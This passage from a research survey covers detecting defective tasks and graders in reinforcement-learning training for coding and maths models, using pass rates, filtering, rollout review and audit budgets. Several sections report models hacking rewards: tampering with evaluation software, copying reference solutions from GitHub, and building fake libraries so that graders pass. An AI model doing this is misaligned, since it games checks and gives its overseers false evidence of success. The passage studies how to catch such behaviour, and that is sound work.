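Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tried to avoid assuming any particular curve. For each pair of items, their method finds the non-decreasing function that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other. It measures how much of the variation that function explains, makes the figure negative if the two items move in opposite directions, and averages over all pairs. On three AI benchmarks, the method ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one with probability 0.91, 0.87 and 0.86. An ordinary correlation scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, so the new method had little or no advantage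 there.

The score still worked well in smaller samples of 50 models and 200 items, and it takes seconds to compute. Some of the bad-item labels came from Truong and colleagues, who had used correlations to choose which items to review. That may have favoured methods of this type. The score also doesn't show what is wrong with an item, so a person still has to read it.

Extreme pass rates alone can be evidence that a task is broken. In *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering benchmark, 21 models answered 380 multiple-choice questions. The organisers mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right with 20 that every model got right. Experts from 17 research groups reviewed all 40 without knowing which were which. They recommended changing or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest. The reviewers blamed ambiguous phrasing, unclear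 superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer.

The blind comparison makes this small audit unusually convincing about hard questions. A perfect pass rate doesn't guarantee that a question is sound, since a quarter of the easiest questions also needed changes.

### One policy that keeps learning

All these methods need results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to seven, the precision of their 100 strongest flags fell from 98% to 71%, slightly below the precision they got by simply counting disagreements. A training run has only one policy. Its saved versions, or checkpoints, differ in ability but behave alike in most other ways, so 60 checkpoints provide much less information than 60 separate models.

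In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank six models from weakest to strongest, collect 20 answers from each, and flag an item if success falls from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain. The same test could use checkpoints, which have a natural order, in place of the models. It would then flag tasks on which the policy got worse while it improved overall.

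The method's flags depend heavily on the models in the sequence. It flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items when the sequence used one family of Qwen models, and 28.1% when it used a mixture of models from several developers. A flag from one policy's checkpoints could therefore reflect that policy's quirks.

A more serious problem is that training on the tasks can hide grading errors. A wrong answer key in a benchmark is noticeable because the models have not learned it. A policy in training learns to match its grader, errors included, so its pass rate on a wrongly graded task can rise along with its pass rates on other tasks. The correlation that would have revealed the error then becomes positive.

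Land and Bikel may have found a case of this. Their method flagged some benchmark labels as wrong. One reward model, which scores other models' answers, matched 78% of those labels, while comparable models matched 38%. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets that may overlap with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not see the training data, so tuning towards the benchmarks is another possible explanation.

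A developer can avoid this problem by collecting results before training, from models that have never trained on the tasks. Having 60 models attempt each of 32,000 tasks once would take 1.92 million rollouts, about 2% of the number in Reflection's run. It is harder to find 60 sufficiently different models that can handle long agentic tasks. With only a few models, the developer can still look for tasks that a weak model passes and several strong ones fail.

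### Dynamic filtering

Many training systems automatically drop the tasks with the most suspicious pass rates. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, introduced dynamic sampling, in which the system samples more tasks than it needs, discards those that every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and continues until the batch is full. With this filter, the model reached the same performance faster.

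Continuing to sample a single task until it yields both a pass and a failure would be expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

If a system keeps attempting a task until it has seen both a pass and a failure, it needs three attempts on average when the pass rate is 50% and about 50 when it is 2%. It would never stop on an impossible task, so it needs a cutoff.

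Recipes differ in what happens to a discarded task.

- In *ReNCE* (2026), a task that fails the filter can return later as the policy changes, but a task with a pass rate above 80% leaves the pool for good.
- *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called SRPO that removes tasks after every rollout passes but keeps the ones that every rollout failed, because a later policy may solve them.

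Filtering tasks by pass rate saves compute but may also discard evidence that tasks are broken. If the system throws away all-fail groups without recording them, nobody will see that one template produced 400 impossible tasks. Permanently banning tasks with pass rates above 80% likewise removes a task soon after the policy has learned to exploit its loophole. The ban prevents further harm from that task, but the policy keeps the behavior it learned, and the template can go on producing similar tasks. Saving the task's identifier, the pass count and the training step for every discarded group would take very little storage.

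Filtering out tasks that the model never solves also fails to remove the flawed tasks that influence the policy most. In the set that Zhang and colleagues trained on, this filter would remove only 4% of the groups in which flawed tasks affected the policy, and it would keep the 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved.

They tested this by replacing the never-solved tasks with tasks the model sometimes solved. They also trained on an audited task set of the same size as the original and similar difficulty. The table gives averages over three runs.

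| Training set | Groups with unequal rewards | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | SWE-bench Pro tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 61.6% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 70.8% | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 65.9% | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Replacing the never-solved tasks gave the policy more groups to learn from, but it performed no better across the two benchmarks than when trained on the original set. Training on the audited tasks gave better results on both. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each set had only three runs, and results differed by a few points between runs.

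Zhu and Kang reached a compatible result for mathematics problems with wrong answers. None of the five newer training algorithms they tested, including DAPO, did better than ordinary GRPO on the same faulty data.

### Faulty graders with healthy learning curves

Pass rates are best at finding the defects that do the least damage to training. An impossible task is easy to spot because its pass rate stays at zero, but it also has no effect on a group-relative update. A task with an exploitable grader does more damage and is harder to spot, because its pass rate can climb steadily from 10% to 70%, just as it would if the policy were learning to solve the task.

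*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. For most models, training rewards were lower when more of the references were wrong. But a Llama model trained on competition mathematics learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, so its reward curves were nearly identical however many answers were wrong.

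Yang and colleagues call a wrong reference answer active if the policy can produce it, and so earn reward for it, and inactive if the policy never does. Only an inactive wrong answer results in a pass rate of zero.

The same problem appears in coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on the tasks they audited. They counted a patch as wrong only if two families of language models both judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong. The share was between 19% and 36% at every pass count from one to eight, so a task's pass rate was almost no help in judging whether its passes were genuine.

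In this case the policy did not seem to be learning to exploit the weak tests. Zhang and colleagues had written stronger tests for 143 tasks, and these would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout training, with no upward trend. Adding the stronger tests to the grader lowered the reward on those tasks by about 13 points but made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. Training reward can therefore move in the opposite direction to the quality of the grader.

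### What successful rollouts show

A successful rollout shows how the policy earned its reward. *The Verification Horizon* describes an automated review of the commands, file edits and network requests that led to each patch. In 4.3% of rollouts, the model had retrieved a ready-made solution. These rollouts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts, and accounted for about 5% of all passes. In another 8.3%, the model had tampered with the evaluation software, though only 41% of those passed. Most of this retrieval and tampering would not be visible in the final patch and its test results.

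The Qwen team combined this kind of monitoring with a filter for unclear or mismatched tasks. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

Reflection also had a model review successful rollouts for reward hacking and for environment faults such as missing tools. Failed rollouts are worth reading too, because comparing them with successful ones shows what the grader is rewarding. One task from pandas, a Python data library, requires a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't specify the wording. In one group of eight rollouts that Zhang and colleagues studied, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different. The update was therefore rewarding the model for recalling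 a sentence, even though the 25% pass rate made the task look suitably difficult.

Another moto task had tests for a second feature that its bug report did not mention. Of 40 rollouts during training, 30 did what the report asked but received no reward. The only rollout that passed did more than the report asked.

Developers can partly automate this comparison by switching off a suspect check and rerunning the tests on the failed rollouts. Zhang and colleagues did this for 20 flawed tasks, and 30% of the failed rollouts then passed. In 26 of the 49 rollout groups that had influenced the policy, at least one rollout had failed only because of the suspect checks.

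Reading is less reliable when the process looks honest and the mistake is subtle. One pandas patch passed every test but ignored a setting called `into`, and only a script that used the setting exposed the fault. Two of the researchers judged 15 such wrong patches without knowing the earlier verdicts. One recognised 10 as incorrect and the other recognised 12.

The most important successes to read are the first ones on a task whose pass rate had long been zero and those from a template whose pass rate has just jumped. If a quarter of a task's passing rollouts use a shortcut, reading one gives a 25% chance of seeing it, and reading five gives a 76% chance. When a shortcut works across a whole template, reading one passing rollout from each of several tasks is as likely to reveal it as reading the same number from one task, and also shows whether it has spread.

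## Dividing a fixed review budget among the checks

Screens, pass rates and rollout logs can flag more suspect tasks in a large task set than any team can read. The team has to divide its review hours between confirming those suspects and reading tasks that no check has flagged.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then covered those.

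In one review, investigator agents worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The researcher confirmed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. So 70% of the filter's flags were right by the first count, and 87% by the second.

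The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The largest gap was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). A lab that used only the agents' labels on a training set could therefore undercount a particularly harmful kind of defect.

The human review that OpenAI describes covered only flagged tasks, so it did not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. If 10% of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 290, or 40% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% in effect counts all 445 as sound.

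A later clean-up of the same benchmark suggests that there can be many such misses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran two automatic audits. One compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. The other read failed attempts by four coding agents and judged whether the task was to blame. Together, the audits also flagged 200 tasks, though not necessarily the same ones. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks, or about two hours per task, and rejected the flags on 45 of them.

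A final review then covered the whole set. By the published counts, it edited 323 of the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged. Most of these edits changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran a whole repository's tests when only a few were needed. But in at least 77 of the unflagged tasks, about one in seven, the instructions left out a requirement that the tests enforced, and it had to be added. An earlier round of checking and repair had also missed these omissions.

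### The order of checks in two training pipelines

The developers of training sets run their checks in different orders. For mined coding tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this sequence:

1. An agent builds the environment and writes a grader. Reflection runs the grader before and after the reference change, then tests the task again through the system used in training.
2. Model judges read the statement, the reference solution, the tests and the command that runs them. Reflection rewrites statements that it can repair and has the judges read them again.
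3. A stricter review, without the reference solution, asks whether a solver could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether incomplete work could pass. Each question goes to a model three times, and one valid objection is enough to reject the task.
4. Two agents investigate by running code. One looks for reasonable solutions that the grader rejects. The other lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to pass with incomplete work.
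5. Reflection balances the set across languages and repositories and drops tasks that a reference model solves reliably.
6. During training, more judges examine successful submissions and groups of rollouts with no successes.

The third step rejects a task if any of its nine calls objects. If each call wrongly objected to 3% of sound tasks, and the errors were independent, the step would reject 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of the sound tasks. Reflection does not give the actual rate.

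The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes the text checks first. A model writes a new task statement from the reference solution and the tests, and a clarity check removes statements that are ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. One agent then builds the environment, and another accepts it only if more than 90% of the expected tests are found and repeated runs give the same results. Checking the text first avoids building environments for unclear tasks, but it uses model calls on tasks that may never run. Many of those calls could be wasted, because even the improved builder succeeded only 57.2% of the time.

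| Step | What the developers report about its errors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter | 70–87% of flags confirmed, misses not measured |
| Reflection's execution checks | Rules for passing, no error rate |
| Reflection's judges and investigating agents | No error rate, though human experts checked the judges for terminal tasks |
| KAT-Coder's clarity check | No error rate |
| KAT-Coder's environment check | A build success rate, but no rate of wrong acceptances |
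| KAT-Coder's sandbox during training | Faults in about 16% of sampled early rollouts, errors below 2% after repairs |

Only the last row gives an error rate for a training pipeline, and that rate came from sampling rollouts. The KAT-Coder team had spent considerable effort tuning its learning algorithm before the sample showed that the sandbox was causing many of the failures.

### Spending 1,000 reviewer hours

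In this invented example, a lab has 32,000 tasks and 1,000 reviewer hours. Of the tasks, 24,000 are mined and 8,000 come from 80 templates. Reviewers read the templates first, because fixing one template corrects 100 tasks. An automatic screen then checks all 32,000 tasks and flags 4,000. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged tasks and another of the 28,000 unflagged ones. Once training starts, they also read successful rollouts.

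| What reviewers read | Number read | Hours each | Total hours | What they find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 80 of 80 | 2.5 | 200 | 4 faulty, affecting 400 tasks |
| Flagged tasks | 300 of 4,000 | 1 | 300 | 180 defective |
| Successful rollouts | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 12 shortcuts |
| Unflagged tasks | 300 of 28,000 | 1 | 300 | 15 defective |

Reviewers correct two tasks on average for each hour they spend on templates. They find an average of 0.6 defective tasks per hour when reading flagged tasks, and 0.05 when reading unflagged ones. If the lab only wanted to find as many defects as possible, it would never have reviewers read unflagged tasks.

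Reviewers need the unflagged sample to estimate what share of defective tasks the screen catches, because reading more flagged tasks wouldn't reveal how many it misses. They found defects in 60% of the flagged sample, which implies about 2,400 defective tasks in the whole flagged group. In the unflagged sample they found defects in 5%, which implies that the screen missed about 1,400, with a 95% interval of roughly 850 to 2,260. By these estimates, the screen caught about 2,400 of 3,800 defective tasks, or 63%. Given the uncertainty in the number of misses, that share could be from about 52% to 74%. The true number of misses is probably higher than estimated, because reviewers overlook defects too.

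If the lab deleted every flagged task, the defect rate would fall from about 12% to 5%. Without the sample of unflagged tasks, the lab might have assumed that the remaining rate was close to zero.

The 15 missed defects also help the lab to plan the next 1,000 hours. Suppose 10 of them are low-coverage tests, and all 10 come from a group of 7,000 unflagged tasks whose tests a language model wrote. That group supplied 75 of the 300 sampled tasks, so its defect rate is about 13%, compared with 2% for the other 21,000. The screen is clearly poor at spotting weak tests, and confirming more of its flags would not help. The lab could change the division like this:

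| What reviewers work on | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and prompts | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Flagged tasks | 300 hours | 150 hours |
| Successful rollouts | 200 hours | 450 hours |
| Random unflagged tasks | 300 hours | 300 hours |

The first 100 hours go to rewriting the prompt that produced the weak tests and building a check that tries incomplete patches on all 7,000 tasks. Most of the 450 hours go to reviewing rollouts from those tasks, since the policy may already be exploiting the weak tests.

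The random sample stays the same size, because the lab needs a fresh one to see whether the repairs worked. But it can now divide the sample better. The overall estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's defect rate. This gives about 2,380 for the 7,000 tasks and 3,090 for the others, so reviewers would read 130 tasks from the first group and 170 from the second. A sample in proportion to size alone would contain 75 and 225.

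If the 15 misses had no common cause, the lab would do better to make the screen more sensitive or add a second one, and accept more false flags. If the sample had contained no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate would be 1%, and the lab could move some hours from the sample to rollouts.

The estimated hours per item can also be badly wrong. In the audit for *QUEST*, a single research task could have over 100 scoring criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and took more than an hour to inspect. A lab could time reviewers on 20 tasks before deciding how to divide the budget.

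Zhang and colleagues audited unflagged SWE-Gym tasks in this way. They randomly chose 79 tasks that their two models had cleared and ran the full procedure of writing alternative fixes and debating the results. It found two defective tasks, one of them disputed, for a rate of 2.5% (95% interval about 0.7% to 9%). Because the same models did the second check, it could not reveal defects that both tend to miss. As a small independent check, two of the researchers judged 30 test requirements that the audit had not flagged. One found 3 that the statement and repository left open, and the other found 1.

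### Why several checks can miss the same defect

Suppose a set of tasks passes through three checks, each of which misses 20% of defects. If the misses are independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of defects get through all three. But if half of each check's misses are defects that none of the three can detect, at least 10% of defects get through, over 12 times as many.

Synthetic tasks are especially prone to this problem because related language models may write, screen and solve them. Suppose the model that wrote the earlier request for the "most popular" restaurants also wrote a grader that ranks them by rating. A related model screens the task, interprets "popular" the same way, and finds no error. The policy also ranks by rating, so it passes, and the pass rate looks normal. A user who meant the number of reviews would get the wrong list, even though the task passed every check.

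*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures shared errors among models that judge which of two answers is better. It converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, using the same correction as for several tasks from one template. Ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

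Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the same tests, strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those from a single company (0.40). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even after allowing for a common developer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

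Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors, so passing doubtful cases between the two kinds of judge gained little.

None of these three studies tested judges on defective training tasks, where the correlations could be higher or lower. Still, they suggest several ways to make a second check more useful:

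- Mix strong and weak models. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of strong and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six strong ones raised their worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one dataset, though, three strong judges alone gave slightly more accurate majority votes than the mixture (93.3% against 91.5%).
- Withhold information that could steer the second check. Reflection hides the reference solution from its stricter review, and OpenAI's engineers formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis.
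- Require a result from running code. A patch that the tests reject is stronger evidence than another model's opinion, though someone still has to decide whether the patch is reasonable.
- Have people label a random set of tasks, and count how often the checks miss the same defects. People have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones as the models.

### Repairing and deleting tasks

In the invented example, the reviewers read only 300 of the 4,000 flagged tasks. Deleting the other 3,700 would remove about 2,220 defective tasks and 1,480 sound ones. The lost sound tasks would be worth $74 if each task cost five cents, and almost $1.5 million if a vendor charged $1,000 each.

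Confirming a flag by hand makes sense only for expensive tasks. Engineers in the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* project needed about two hours per flagged task. At the hourly rate implied by Oliva and colleagues' estimates of labelling costs, that would cost roughly $190, about the price of the cheapest vendor tasks. A machine audit costs much less per task. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on language models, so the same procedure on 32,000 tasks would cost about $42,000 or more, compared with about $95,000 for 1,000 reviewer hours.

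Strict filters can also remove most of the set. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 17,861 mined tasks that had passed the usual execution checks. An agent wrote plausible wrong patches and unusual correct ones for the tasks, then graded them with the scorer used in training. 7,500 tasks passed, including 1,233 with rewritten statements. The largest group of rejects, 5,351 tasks, had tests that accepted a wrong patch.

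Liu and colleagues were able to save 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks in that group by strengthening their tests. They then trained a small model on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps with the new tests, but never more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. Each result comes from a single run. The stronger tests that Zhang and colleagues wrote had made no detectable difference, but they caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches, so a modest benefit could have been hard to see.

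Deleting every task that a determined agent can cheat on may be just as wasteful. In a sample of 49 tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 35 of the 39 passable ones were also hackable. Reflection deleted every terminal task that its adversarial agent cheated on, but losing tasks matters less when starting with several million.

The choice between repair and deletion depends partly on where the fault is:

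| Fault | Usual action |
|---|---|
| The statement omits behaviour that users would see | Add the requirement |
| The tests accept wrong work | Strengthen them, or delete the task if nobody can |
| The tests demand a private name or one particular implementation | Delete the task, or rewrite the tests |
| A template or prompt causes the fault | Repair it and generate the tasks again |

One task that Dan and colleagues repaired was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the test expected "Sample" for a folder called `Sample.app`, but the instructions did not mention removing the `.app` ending. No agent had passed in their earlier runs. Once the instructions stated the rule, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

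The same approach would be a mistake if the test demanded a private function name. Adding the name to the statement would let the policy pass, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, it would change the task from fixing a bug to copying one implementation.

Repairs fail often enough to need their own checks. Zhang and colleagues attempted to repair 588 statements and accepted only 184. Most of the rest failed checks such as one for leaked solutions. Dan and colleagues gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. A repair can also make a task too easy. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) re-examined 100 selected tasks and kept 82, removing those that were still broken or had become too easy.

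### Repeating the checks as the policy improves

A trial run before training can miss a shortcut that matters later. If the shortcut appears in one rollout in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 rollouts has only about a 10% chance of including it. A full training run with 100 rollouts on each of 32,000 tasks would include it about 320 times, even if training didn't make it more common.

Stronger models also find new ways around old fixes. During the clean-up of SWE-Bench Pro, one frontier model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues then cut off all network access except to the model itself. Some agents could no longer download software libraries their solutions needed, so they made fake ones. Solutions using the fake libraries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own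 container but failed in a clean one.

Audits have to continue after training starts. Reflection examined rollouts after every round of experiments and removed tasks where it found new forms of reward hacking. It also moved the graders for its synthetic terminal tasks out of the agent's environment after finding that graders inside it were too easy to exploit.

A stronger policy can also help find over-strict tests. In the audits by Dan and colleagues, reading strong agents' failed attempts exposed 39 suspect tasks that comparing the documents had missed. Some of these defects appeared only when an agent was good enough to write a reasonable solution, which the tests then rejected.

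Some checks need repeating more often than others. Execution checks take little effort and can run again whenever a task, grader or sandbox changes. Reviewers have to read successful rollouts throughout the run, so a lab that uses all 1,000 hours before training starts has none left to look for shortcuts the policy discovers later. Statements need another reading only when someone edits them or a much better screen becomes available.
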